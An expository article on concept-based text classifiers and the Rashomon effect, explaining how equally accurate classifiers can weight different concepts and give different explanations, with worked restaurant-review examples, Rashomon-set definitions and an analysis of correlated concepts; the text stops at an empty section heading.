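# Equally accurate concept-based text classifiers that weight different concepts (the Rashomon effect)

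## How a concept-based text classifier reaches a decision

A concept-based text classifier labels a text in two stages. It first scores the text on a list of concepts with plain names, such as "praises the food" or "mentions smoking". It then combines the scores into a label, usually by multiplying each one by a weight and adding up the results. The weighted scores also explain the label, which is the main attraction over an ordinary neural network, whose thousands of internal numbers have no names. Researchers have built such classifiers for restaurant reviews, news articles, clinical notes and hate speech. Two classifiers can be equally accurate on the same data but weight different concepts, so the explanation depends on which one someone trained. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same killing.

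Here, a *concept* is a property of a text, stated in words, that a person or a model can score as absent, present or present to some degree. A classifier's *concept vocabulary* is the list of concepts it may use. Its *concept scorer* turns a text into concept scores, and its *final layer* turns those scores into a label. If the final layer takes only the concept scores as input, the classifier is a *concept bottleneck model*, a design that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced for images in 2020.

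Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, surveyed more than 100 papers on these models. They separate choosing concepts from detecting them in data, two steps that most earlier work had left implicit. They also state the design's assumption that the text holds no further information about the label once the concept scores are known. If the concepts do not capture enough information for this to hold, either accuracy falls or the scores carry label information that the concepts' names do not cover, which is called leakage.

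### Scores, weights and contributions

Building such a classifier starts with the vocabulary, and there is a great deal of freedom in it. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, give the example of predicting hospital readmission from doctors' notes. "Smoking status" is a sensible concept, but so are "has quit smoking" and the broader "substance use", and the refinements never run out. The scorer then gives every text a number for every concept. In the simplest case the concept is a yes/no question ("Does the doctor note describe an elderly patient?") with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Last, a standard fitting procedure such as logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the known labels. For two classes, the finished classifier is

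P(y = 1 | x) = σ(θ₀ + Σₖ θₖφₖ(x))

Here x is the text, φₖ(x) is its score on concept k, and θₖ is the weight of that concept. The intercept θ₀ is the value of the sum in the brackets when every score is zero. This sum is the *logit*, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A positive logit means a probability above one half. With more than two classes, each class has its own set of weights, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest sum.

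The product θₖφₖ(x) is the *contribution* of concept k to the decision on text x. The weight θₖ is the same for every text, but the contribution also depends on the text's score φₖ(x), so a concept with a very large weight contributes nothing to the decision on a text that scores zero on it.

In an invented example, a classifier predicts whether a reviewer would recommend a restaurant, using four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each concept scores +1 for praise, −1 for a complaint and 0 if the review doesn't mention it or gives a mixed opinion (for noise, +1 means the reviewer liked how quiet the room was). The weights are 1.0 for food, 0.8 for service, 2.0 for ambiance and 0.4 for noise, with an intercept of 0.2. A review reads: "The lamb was superb. The dining room is bleak, though, and so loud that we gave up on talking." It scores +1 for food, 0 for service, −1 for ambiance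 and −1 for noise. The logit is 0.2 + 1.0 + 0 − 2.0 − 0.4 = −1.2, which gives a probability of recommendation of about 23%. The largest contribution is the −2.0 from ambiance, twice the size of the next largest.

The weights alone rank concepts by importance only if the scores share a scale. If the scorer rated ambiance from −10 to +10 instead, the same classifier would have an ambiance weight of 0.2, which looks less important than the 0.4 for noise, although every prediction and contribution would be unchanged. A common remedy is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its concept's scores, which gives how far the logit moves for a typical change in that concept. This also reduces the apparent importance of concepts that have large weights but rarely come up.

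Many explanation tools report SHAP values instead of raw contributions. A concept's SHAP value measures how far that concept moved the output from the classifier's average output. SHAP values are based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players. To compute them, a tool reveals the concept scores one at a time, records how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages each concept's changes over all possible orders.

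For a linear final layer this collapses to something simple, provided that one treats the concepts as independent, so that knowing one score says nothing about the others. Let S be the set of concepts already revealed, and write E[φₖ] for the average score of concept k over the data. The expected logit at that point is

θ₀ + Σ_(k in S) θₖφₖ(x) + Σ_(k not in S) θₖE[φₖ]

Revealing one more concept j swaps θⱼE[φⱼ] for θⱼφⱼ(x) and leaves every other term alone. The change is the same whatever S contains, so averaging over orders does nothing, and the SHAP value of concept j on the logit scale is

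θⱼ(φⱼ(x) − E[φⱼ])

A concept's SHAP value here is its contribution minus the average contribution, or the *centred contribution*. Suppose the average scores in the restaurant data are 0.6 for food, 0.2 for service and 0.1 each for ambiance and noise. Praise for the food has a SHAP value of only +0.4, because most reviews praise the food. Service gets −0.16 even though the review never mentions it, because an unmentioned concept scores slightly below the average for service. Ambiance gets −2.2 and noise −0.44. The four values add up to −2.4, the difference between this review's logit of −1.2 and the average logit of 1.2. If complaints about ambiance and noise tend to occur together, knowing one score changes the expected value of the other, and a version of SHAP that takes this into account no longer gives the simple formula.

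### Where the scores come from

The formula is silent on how φₖ(x) comes about, and this is where the systems of 2023 and 2024 differ most.

The most direct approach is to have people label the concepts. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used pretrained language models such as BERT, which have already learned from large amounts of general text. They added a small layer with one output per concept, followed by a linear final layer, and called the result a concept-bottleneck-enabled pretrained language model (CBE-PLM). A restaurant concept such as food can be positive, negative or unknown.

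Three ways of training a concept-based classifier have been tested on restaurant and film reviews with human concept labels. In independent training, the scorer and the final layer learn separately from the human labels. In sequential training, the final layer learns from the scorer's outputs. In joint training, both parts learn at the same time from concept and task labels. Joint training gave the best results on both concepts and task, although an ordinary fine-tuned model without the bottleneck usually had the highest task score. However, joint training can let the task labels influence the concept scores, and Feng and colleagues single it out as having a particularly severe risk of leakage.

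Labeling concepts by hand is expensive because someone may have to read a whole text to judge one concept. Tan and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT propose more concepts, such as a film's soundtrack, and fill in missing labels.

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) dropped the human labels in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*. In their Text Bottleneck Models, GPT-4 generates the concepts and scores each text on them. The system adds concepts one at a time. Suppose it has only atmosphere and food quality, and two reviews praise both, but one reviewer gave five stars and the other gave three because the menu was limited. The two reviews have identical scores, so no final layer can tell them apart. The system shows GPT-4 texts like these that the current classifier gets wrong and prompts it for a concept that would separate them, such as menu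 variety. It keeps the new concept if predictions on a sample of the training data improve by more than a set threshold, and it repeats the process for up to 30 rounds.

Each concept has a question, a list of allowed answers and a number for each answer, typically +1, −1 or 0. GPT-4 picks out relevant snippets of the text and then answers the question, with no training examples for that concept. The prompt's worked examples also include one concept scored from −1 to 2 and another scored from −2 to 1. Ludan and colleagues measure a concept's importance by the absolute size of its weight, so using a different scale for a concept directly affects the ranking.

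With about 250 training texts per dataset, the method averaged 89.6% accuracy on three sentiment tasks, compared with 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. On six other tasks, including topic classification and fake news detection, it averaged 74.5%, compared with 82.3%. GPT-4 also scored concepts more accurately in some subjects than in others. For the median concept, its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human annotators' scores in restaurant reviews but only 0.32 in fake news, partly because it scored concepts like "fact checking" without access to any outside source.

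One model answer per text and concept is affordable for 250 texts. For DBpedia, an encyclopedia dataset with 560,000 training texts, and a vocabulary of 476 concepts it would mean some 267 million calls. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, designed their system, CB-LLM, around this problem:

1. ChatGPT writes a list of concepts for each class.
2. A sentence embedding model, which turns any piece of text into a vector, measures how similar each training text is to each concept.
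3. A correction step sets negative similarities to zero, along with every score for a concept from the list of a class other than the text's own.
4. A pretrained language model with a concept layer on top learns to reproduce these scores.
5. A linear final layer learns to predict the class from the concept layer's positive outputs, under a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero.

The finished classifier needs no calls to a large language model. On four text datasets, its accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa's, and on two of them it was slightly higher. Much of this accuracy comes from the correction step, which, oddly, uses the label that the classifier is supposed to predict. For example, a favourable review gets a training score of zero for every concept on the negative list, even if it complains about prices.

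Sun and colleagues define an explanation as the concepts that contribute most to the output, where a concept's contribution is its weight times its activation. They also showed that these contributions drive the output. When they removed the concept "overpriced" from a classifier of Yelp reviews, 2,726 test reviews switched from negative to positive, and a separate language model classified 79% of those as complaining of high prices.

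Work since 2025 has mostly tried to make the vocabulary easier to build or the concepts easier to check. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) build concept labels with a small language model instead of human annotation or a large model, though they still add concepts one by one. *ClinStructor* (2025) extracts all features from clinical notes in a single step. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), on hate speech and replies to it, restricts the vocabulary to simple adjectives, on the grounds that free-text descriptions follow no common format and both people and models can judge an adjective easily.

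*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) departs further from the basic pipeline by attaching small modules to several layers of a pretrained network. Each module turns every word piece into a set of concept activations and scales each activation by a learned gate between 0 and 1. The model then pools the results into one summary per layer. For each label, the final stage applies a linear layer to a weighted mix of these summaries.

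The system learns its concepts during training, with penalties for redundancy, instead of starting from a fixed list. Language models then name each concept based on the phrases that activate it most. A concept's contribution to a label (here "support") is the product of three factors instead of two: its activation, its weight for the label, and the share of attention that its layer received. That share changes from text to text, so the concept's effective weight does too. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, two versions of the system reached 94.4% and 95.1% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for a single run of CB-LLM with its ChatGPT-written concepts.

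### One review, two explanations

Suppose a second team trains a restaurant classifier, B, with the same four concepts and the same scorer as the classifier above (A). The only difference is that the weights of ambiance and noise are swapped. The two classifiers compare as follows on the review of the superb lamb in the loud, bleak room.

| | Score | Weight in A | Contribution in A | Weight in B | Contribution in B |
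|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Service | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ambiance | −1 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Noise | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Intercept | | | +0.2 | | +0.2 |
| Logit | | | −1.2 | | −1.2 |

Classifiers A and B both give a 23% chance that the reviewer would recommend the place, so both predict no recommendation. But an owner would redecorate after reading A's explanation and buy acoustic panels after reading B's. Centring does not remove this difference, because the SHAP values of ambiance and noise also swap between the two classifiers.

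A and B agree on every review in which ambiance and noise have the same score. But if a reviewer writes only that the room is charming but deafening, A predicts an 86% chance of a recommendation and B predicts 20%. If such reviews are rare in the test data, A and B will have almost the same accuracy.

A disagreement like this can arise in any of the three parts of the pipeline. It can come from the vocabulary, because a classifier whose concept list omits noise cannot give noise as a reason and will probably attribute some of its effect to ambiance. It can also come from the scorer. If a review complains only that the room was loud, one language model may score that as a complaint about ambiance and another may not, so the two classifiers get different scores for the same concept. Even when the vocabulary and scorer are the same, the disagreement can come from the final layer, as with A and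 B.

In real text classifiers too, a concept can evidently have a weight in one final layer and none in another, with almost no difference in accuracy. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), an earlier paper on CB-LLM, compared final layers with and without the penalty that sets weights to zero. Accuracy on AG News was 94.67% with the penalty and 94.62% without it. On film reviews, it was 94.78% with the penalty and 94.73% without it.

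## When two concept classifiers count as equally good

Statisticians met this problem in ordinary regression before anyone built concept-based classifiers. Breiman (2001) considered choosing the best linear regression that uses only five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. He gave three such equations as an illustration. Only one variable appears in more than one equation. It appears in two, with coefficients of −0.6 and −13.2.

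Breiman called this the Rashomon Effect and found it in other kinds of model. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He also warned about the common practice of deleting the less important variables from a logistic regression. If an analyst cuts 15 variables to four, a slight change in the data may well produce a different four. The penalty on CB-LLM's final layer also deletes variables by setting many weights to zero, so the list of remaining concepts may be unstable for the same reason.

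Breiman used this to argue against fitting a simple model and then treating it as a description of how the data arose. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains that if many different models fit equally well, the analyst cannot determine which of them generated the data.

### The Rashomon set

Breiman left "about the same error" informal. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned it into a definition with four ingredients: a class of models F, a loss L that measures how bad a prediction is, a reference model f_ref, and a tolerance ε. The *Rashomon set* is

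R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f, Z)] ≤ E[L(f_ref, Z)] + ε }

Here Z is a labelled example and E is the average over the whole population of examples. The set contains every model in the class whose average loss is at most ε above that of the reference model. Nobody can observe the whole population, so in practice people average over a sample, which gives the *empirical* Rashomon set.

Fisher and colleagues prefer a reference model fixed in advance, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses or a model chosen on a separate part of the data. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) instead uses the model with the lowest training loss. If the reference comes from inside the class, a weaker one only makes the set larger, because the set still contains every model within ε of the best one. For a text classifier already in use, that classifier is the natural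 reference. The set then shows whether an equally good classifier could have given the reader a different explanation.

No theory determines what ε should be. A hospital might accept a loss of half a percentage point of accuracy in exchange for a clearer explanation, and a spam filter's owner might accept two points. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) allow several performance measures at once, each with its own tolerance. They also compare two models directly instead of comparing each with a reference. As a result, with a tolerance of one point, classifiers at 90.0% and 90.8% accuracy count as equally good, and so do those at 90.8% and 91.6%, but those at 90.0% and 91.6% do not.

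The choice of data matters more for concept-based classifiers than for most models. Adding a concept cannot raise the lowest training loss that an unpenalised final layer can reach, because the layer could give the new concept a weight of zero. A longer vocabulary therefore has an automatic advantage on training data. Fisher and colleagues similarly note that an extreme member of an empirical set, which fits the sample well and relies heavily on one variable, may have overfitted. Comparing classifiers on validation texts removes the advantage of a longer vocabulary, provided that nobody used the same texts to choose the concepts.

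### One model, three parts

In a concept-based classifier, the class F has to cover more than the weights. Fisher and colleagues allow a class to mix several forms of model, such as all linear models and all small decision trees. They also list variable selection and data measurement among the reasons that members may differ. Choosing a vocabulary is a kind of variable selection, and choosing a scorer is a kind of measurement. A member of the class is therefore a triple (V, φ, θ) of vocabulary, scorer and final layer, and the class is a union over vocabularies:

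F = ⋃_V { (V, φ, θ) : φ in Φ_V, θ in ℝ^(|V|+1) }

Φ_V is the set of scorers that someone is willing to use for vocabulary V, for example three language models with two prompts each. The vector θ holds one weight for each of the |V| concepts, plus the intercept. If V and φ stay fixed, only the weights can vary. The restaurant classifiers A and B differ only in their weights. How far the weights can move within the tolerance depends largely on how the concepts correlate.

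Semenova and colleagues define their set in terms of input–output functions, but here it is important to count triples, because the same function can have different explanations. Suppose we replace the concept "the room was loud" with "the room was quiet" and reverse both the scores and the weight. The classifier still gives the same probability for every text, but its explanation now names a different concept. Rescaling a concept's scores and adjusting its weight to match also gives a new triple, but a reader would see no difference in the explanation.

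Semenova and colleagues also measure the size of a Rashomon set. Their *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the whole model class that falls inside the set. If the class is finite and every model counts equally, the ratio is the number of good models divided by the total number of models. For concept-based classifiers, the ratio has no natural value because there are infinitely many possible vocabularies, so an analyst can only state it for a fixed list of candidate concepts.

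### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

The Rashomon set contains every good model in the class, including those no training procedure would find. *Underspecification* means that the data and the test score do not determine which of several differently behaving models a training procedure produces.

D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, describes a large study that he and 39 colleagues published in 2020. They examined image classifiers, medical imaging systems, language systems and models that predict clinical risk. For each, they trained several versions that usually differed only in their random initial weights, and checked that all had nearly the same test performance. They then ran stress tests, which measured something that the test score did not, such as accuracy on blurred images or whether a prediction changed when they changed the gender of the pronouns. Results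 varied far more on the stress tests than on the ordinary test, sometimes by an order of magnitude. In the language models, the random seed substantially affected sensitivity to gender.

The design is easy to apply to concept-based classifiers, although none of these were concept-based. A stress test containing only reviews of charming but deafening rooms would distinguish A from B, even if their ordinary test scores were almost the same.

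D'Amour treats underspecification as essentially another name for the Rashomon Effect. The distinction is useful for concept-based classifiers, because retraining with new random seeds can miss most of the Rashomon set. With fixed concept scores and a standard squared penalty on the weights, logistic regression has only one best solution, so ten runs with different seeds will return the same weights even if very different weights would have been almost as good. Stable weights across seeds are therefore poor evidence that the weights are well determined. Seeds do affect the weights when the scorer is a trained neural layer, as in CB-LLM, or when a language model proposes the concepts by random sampling.

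### Same label, different reasons

Ganesh and colleagues distinguish *predictive multiplicity*, where equally good models give different predictions for the same input, from *explanation multiplicity*, where they give different explanations. Either can occur without the other. About 35% of the papers in their review deal with predictive multiplicity.

The review of the superb lamb showed only explanation multiplicity. A and B gave it the same label, but ambiance contributed most in A and noise contributed most in B, a difference that comparing labels alone would not reveal.

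Two classifiers can also have the same concept contributions but make different predictions. Suppose a third classifier has A's weights but an intercept of −0.3 instead of 0.2. For a review that praises the food and complains about the service, food contributes +1.0 and service contributes −0.8 in both classifiers. But A's logit is 0.4 and the third classifier's is −0.1, so only A predicts a recommendation.

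Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how much explanations differ between equally good text classifiers. They trained 20 neural networks on AG News with the same data in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. They counted models as equally good if their accuracy was within 5% of the best model's. Mean accuracy was 91%, and the networks' output probabilities were nearly indistinguishable. For each pair of networks, they compared explanations only on the texts, from a held-out set of 300, that both networks labeled the same way. The explanations still differed widely under most of the methods and measures they tried.

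These explanations scored individual words in an opaque network, so the result shows that the effect exists in text but not how large it is for concepts. Several explanation methods for opaque networks also rely on random sampling, and with too few samples they can give different explanations of the same model on repeated runs. Müller and colleagues had to use 300 samples per explanation, instead of the software's default of 25, to get stable results from KernelSHAP, a sampling-based way to estimate SHAP values. Contributions in a linear final layer are exact, so any difference between two classifiers' contributions comes from the classifiers and not from sampling error.

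Agreement on labels is also a weak guide to whether an explanation can be trusted. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) simulated 81 tabular datasets with known feature importances and took the ten best models for each, all within three percentage points of accuracy. In one dataset, a feature ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another. Across datasets, how well the SHAP rankings matched the true ones had a correlation of 0.79 with agreement between the models' explanations, but only 0.09 with agreement between their predicted labels. The datasets were not text, but the test requires knowing the true feature importances, which real reviews don't provide.

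### How equal is "equally accurate"?

Test accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of texts. Suppose two classifiers label the same 1,000 texts. Only the first is right on 35 of them, only the second is right on 25, and on the other 940 they are both right or both wrong. The first classifier is ahead by ten texts, or one percentage point.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results like these, uses only the 60 texts. If the classifiers were equally accurate in the long run, each of the 60 would be like a fair coin toss. The test statistic is

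(35 − 25)² / (35 + 25) = 100 / 60 ≈ 1.67

which corresponds to p ≈ 0.20 (an exact coin-toss calculation gives about 0.25). In other words, equally accurate classifiers would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. By the same formula, the split would have to reach 38 to 22 before p fell below 0.05.

This does not show that the two classifiers are equally accurate, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to +2.5 points. With a tolerance of one point, the second classifier may or may not belong in a set built around the first. To show that it does, the whole interval has to fit within the tolerance. If the classifiers again differed on 6% of texts, this would take about 1,600 texts with the 90% interval that is usual for such equivalence tests, even if the observed gap were exactly zero. The comparison is also biased if the reference model was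 chosen because it scored highest on the same test texts. The best of 50 candidates probably scored a little above its true accuracy by luck, so its score sets the bar too high for the others.

Some published accuracy gaps amount to only a few texts. On AG News, CB-LLM's final layers with and without the sparsity penalty differ in accuracy by about four of the 7,600 test texts. But classifiers with similar accuracy can still label many texts differently. If the task has two classes, the classifiers in the example disagree on all 60 texts that only one of them gets right. Those texts make up 6% of the test set, six times the accuracy gap. Two classifiers that are both 90% accurate could disagree on as many as 20% of texts if they never got the same text wrong.

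Accuracy is also just one way to measure loss. It depends only on whether each probability falls on the right side of one half. *Log-loss*, which logistic regression minimises, is the average over texts of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true label, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Accuracy and log-loss admit different models to the Rashomon set. Multiplying all of A's weights and its intercept by three changes none of the labels, so the accuracy stays the same. But the review of the superb lamb in the bleak, loud room now gets a 2.7% chance of a recommendation instead of 23%. If that reviewer would recommend the place, the log-loss on the review rises from 1.46 to 3.63. A Rashomon set based on accuracy therefore restricts only the relative sizes of the weights, while one based on log-loss also restricts their overall size.

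A and B can also have equal accuracy but different log-loss. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 test reviews say only that the room was charming but deafening, that ten of those reviewers recommend the place, and that ambiance and noise have equal scores in every other review. A labels all 20 positive and B labels all 20 negative, so each gets ten right and their accuracies are equal. But A's probabilities for these 20 are further from 0.5, so its log-loss over the whole test set is about 0.003 higher. Conversely, lowering the probability of the true label from 0.51 to 0.49 raises the log-loss on that text by only 0.04 but makes the predicted label wrong. Someone who cares about both labels and probabilities can require both accuracy and log-loss to be within tolerance.

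### Measuring how far explanations differ

The first step in comparing two explanations is to turn each into a list of importances, one number per concept. For a single text, a concept's importance can be the absolute value of its contribution. For a dataset, it can be the concept's absolute weight times the standard deviation of its scores, or its average absolute SHAP value. The table applies common comparison measures to A and B. It assumes that all four concepts vary equally, so the importances are just the weights.

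| Measure | What it compares | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 overlap | Whether the most important concept is the same | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | Share of the two most important concepts that both have | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation | The full order of importance, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | −0.8 |
| Cosine similarity | The relative sizes of the importances, from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (same proportions) | 0.56 |

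The rank correlation here is Spearman's, 1 − 6Σdₖ²/(K(K² − 1)), where K is the number of concepts and dₖ is the difference between concept k's two ranks. Ambiance and noise each move by three places, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 18/60 = −0.8. The cosine similarity is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths, which gives 3.24/5.8 = 0.56.

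The same two classifiers look moderately similar by one measure and almost opposite by another. Müller and colleagues found this with real models too. Measures based on the top features often gave very different results from measures based on distance, and which type showed more disagreement depended on the dataset and the explanation method.

The top-k overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the vocabulary. If two classifiers ranked the same K concepts at random, their expected overlap would be k/K. For the top two of four concepts, this is 0.5, exactly the value for A and B. For the top five of the 476 concepts that CB-LLM uses for DBpedia, it is about 0.01, so an overlap of 0.5 would be far above chance. Top-k overlap also counts a concept as shared even if it raises the score in one classifier and lowers it in the other. Müller and colleagues therefore also use a stricter version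 that requires the sign to match.

Rank correlation penalizes a swap between two trivial concepts as much as a swap between the top two. Cosine similarity avoids this, because small importances hardly affect it. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) also multiply each feature's importance by its average importance before taking the cosine, since models may rank unimportant features more or less at random. If the entries are already averages, this amounts to squaring them, and the similarity between A and B drops to 0.15.

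All of these measures require both classifiers to use the same list of concepts. When the lists differ, the first step is to measure *concept coverage*, the share of concepts in one vocabulary that have a counterpart in the other. A counterpart is a concept with the same meaning or nearly the same scores. Coverage depends on the direction of the comparison. If a classifier uses only food, service and atmosphere, and atmosphere counts as a match for ambiance, then it covers three of A's four concepts (75%), while A covers all three of the other classifier's concepts. Weighting each concept by its importance in A raises the 75% to 90%, because the missing concept, noise, matters little in A. Coverage also depends on how strict the matching is, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without the matching rule.

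### What makes the set larger

Noisy labels bring models closer together. Suppose a task has two classes and a random fraction r of the labels is wrong. A classifier with a true error rate of e then has a measured error rate of

r + (1 − 2r)e

because it seems wrong whenever exactly one of the classifier and the label is wrong. Two classifiers with true error rates of 10% and 12% would measure 26% and 27.2% if a fifth of the labels were wrong. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, so with a tolerance of 1.5 points the worse classifier now enters the set. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, identify a further route through the choices that analysts make in training, and show that noisier datasets lead to larger Rashomon ratios. They also argue that predictions within the set tend to become more diverse as label noise increases. Their work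 is on tabular data, but labels for hate speech or fake news are hardly less noisy.

Small samples have a similar effect on explanations. Poiret and colleagues compared SHAP explanations of well-performing models on five tabular datasets as they increased the amount of training data. Explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 examples. On three of the datasets, the explanations moved steadily closer to a consensus as the data grew. Some of that convergence comes from defining the consensus as the models' own average explanation at the largest sample size. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about concept-based classifiers trained on a few hundred texts, such as the Text Bottleneck Models.

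Allowing more vocabularies and scorers also enlarges the set, because new candidates can join and every existing member stays as long as the reference model doesn't change. The Rashomon ratio (the share of models that are good) can still fall, because most of the new candidates may be bad. Semenova, Rudin and Parr found that, on all 52 datasets they tried, making a model class more flexible lowered this share once the class could already fit the data well. They also consider a large set an advantage because it is more likely to contain a model that is simpler, or that relies on features people trust, with almost no loss of accuracy.

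In their simulated data, Wang and colleagues varied the number of features, how strongly the features correlated, and the number of nonlinear terms and the number of interactions in the true relationship. Of these, correlation moved explanations furthest from the truth. When two features carry similar information, a model can use either one and predict almost equally well.

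## Why correlated concepts leave single weights undetermined

With the vocabulary and the scorer fixed, the Rashomon set is a region in the space of final-layer weights. Its shape depends on how the concepts overlap.

### The shape of the set

Let θ* be the weights (and intercept) with the lowest average log-loss, and let δ = θ − θ* be the step from there to some other weights. The loss has no slope at its minimum, so for small steps only its curvature matters. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

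L(θ* + δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ*. If θ* is the reference model, the other weights are within the tolerance when

½δᵀHδ ≤ ε

This describes an ellipsoid centred on θ*. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of H, and the axis with eigenvalue λⱼ has half-length √(2ε/λⱼ), so the ellipsoid is longest in the directions where the loss curves least.

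To see which directions those are, write pᵢ for the predicted probability on text i and Δzᵢ for the change in its logit when the weights move by δ. For log-loss, the left-hand side becomes

½δᵀHδ = ½ × average over texts of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(Δzᵢ)²

The weights affect the loss only through the logits. When concepts overlap, a large change in the weights can leave the loss almost unchanged, because its effects on the logits can cancel out on nearly every text.

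For linear regression with squared loss, the set is exactly an ellipsoid, as *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) notes. For logistic regression, the set has no closed form but is convex, according to *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019), so any weighted average of two good enough sets of weights is also good enough. That paper approximates the set with an ellipsoid fitted to sampled weights. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the Taylor ellipsoid above and adjusts it numerically to make it as large as possible while keeping nearly all of it inside the true set.

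### How far one weight can move

To find the range of a single weight, change it by δₖ and let all the other weights adjust to compensate as well as they can. The smallest possible increase in loss is then δₖ²/(2[H⁻¹]ₖₖ), where [H⁻¹]ₖₖ is the k-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. Setting this equal to ε gives the half-width of the range:

√(2ε[H⁻¹]ₖₖ)

The formula is easier to read if every concept's scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and if pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is roughly the same number h for every text. For the concept weights, H is then h times the correlation matrix R. The best way for the other weights to compensate is to imitate concept k, which amounts to a linear regression of its scores on the other concepts' scores. If that regression explains a share Rₖ² of the variance, only the remaining 1 − Rₖ² still affects the logits, and the half-width becomes

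√(2ε/h) × √(1/(1 − Rₖ²))

The fraction 1/(1 − Rₖ²) is the *variance inflation factor* (VIF) of concept k. It equals 1 when the other concepts cannot predict concept k at all, and 10 when they explain 90% of its variance. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the VIF is the k-th diagonal entry of R⁻¹, and cites the common rule of thumb that a VIF above 10 indicates severe overlap. At a VIF of 10, the range of the weight is about 3.2 times as wide as it would be without overlap. An analyst can compute the VIF before training a final layer, because it requires only the concept scores.

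### Two overlapping concepts

With two concepts, how far each quantity can move from its best value depends on the concepts' correlation r. The table shows these distances for h = 0.2, which corresponds to predicted probabilities of about 0.28 or 0.72, and a tolerance of ε = 0.01 in log-loss.

| Correlation | VIF | One weight | Sum of the two weights | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
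| 0 | 1.0 | ±0.32 | ±0.45 | ±0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | ±0.37 | ±0.37 | ±0.63 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | ±0.53 | ±0.33 | ±1.00 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | ±1.01 | ±0.32 | ±2.00 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | ±2.24 | ±0.32 | ±4.47 |

At a correlation of 0.95, each weight can move by up to 1.01, but the sum of the two weights can move by only 0.32. If the best weights are 1.0 and 1.0, classifiers with weights of about 2.01 and 0.04, in either order, are within the tolerance. If the best weights are 0.6 and 0.6, one of them can turn negative.

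Suppose the two concepts are "the room was loud" and "it was hard to hold a conversation". Moving 0.5 of weight from the first to the second changes a review's logit by 0.5 times the difference between its two scores. Most reviews have the same score on both, so their logits do not change. But raising both weights by 0.5 changes the logit of nearly every review that mentions the noise. The labels therefore determine the total weight on noise quite well, but only the reviews on which the two scores differ provide evidence about how that total is split. If the concepts are yes/no questions that each apply to half the reviews, a correlation of 0.95 means that they differ on 25 reviews in 1,000.

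Sharma and colleagues show that, for two features, the correlation matrix has an eigenvalue of 1 + r in the direction where both weights rise together and 1 − r in the direction where one rises and the other falls. They call directions with small eigenvalues "soft modes", a term from physics for movements that take little energy. At r = 0.95 the eigenvalues are 1.95 and 0.05, so the ellipse is about 6.2 times as long as it is wide. A strong negative correlation makes 1 + r the small eigenvalue instead, so for a pair like "praises the food" and "complains about the food", the data determine the difference between the weights much better than their sum.

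The same calculation shows when classifiers A and B from the restaurant example can both be good. If their weights apply to standardised scores and the best layer gives ambiance and noise 1.2 each, A (2.0 and 0.4) and B (0.4 and 2.0) each have a loss 0.128(1 − r) above the minimum. If ambiance and noise were uncorrelated, the excess loss would be 0.128, far outside the tolerance. At r = 0.95 it is 0.0064, and both classifiers are in the set once r exceeds about 0.92.

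The ranges also depend on h. If a classifier typically gives probabilities of 0.95 or 0.05, h is about 0.05 and all of the ranges roughly double. In practice pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) varies between texts, so the ranges depend mainly on how much the concepts overlap on texts the classifier is unsure about. Two concepts that differ only on texts it is confident about are nearly interchangeable, even if their ordinary correlation is modest.

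### Why concepts in text overlap

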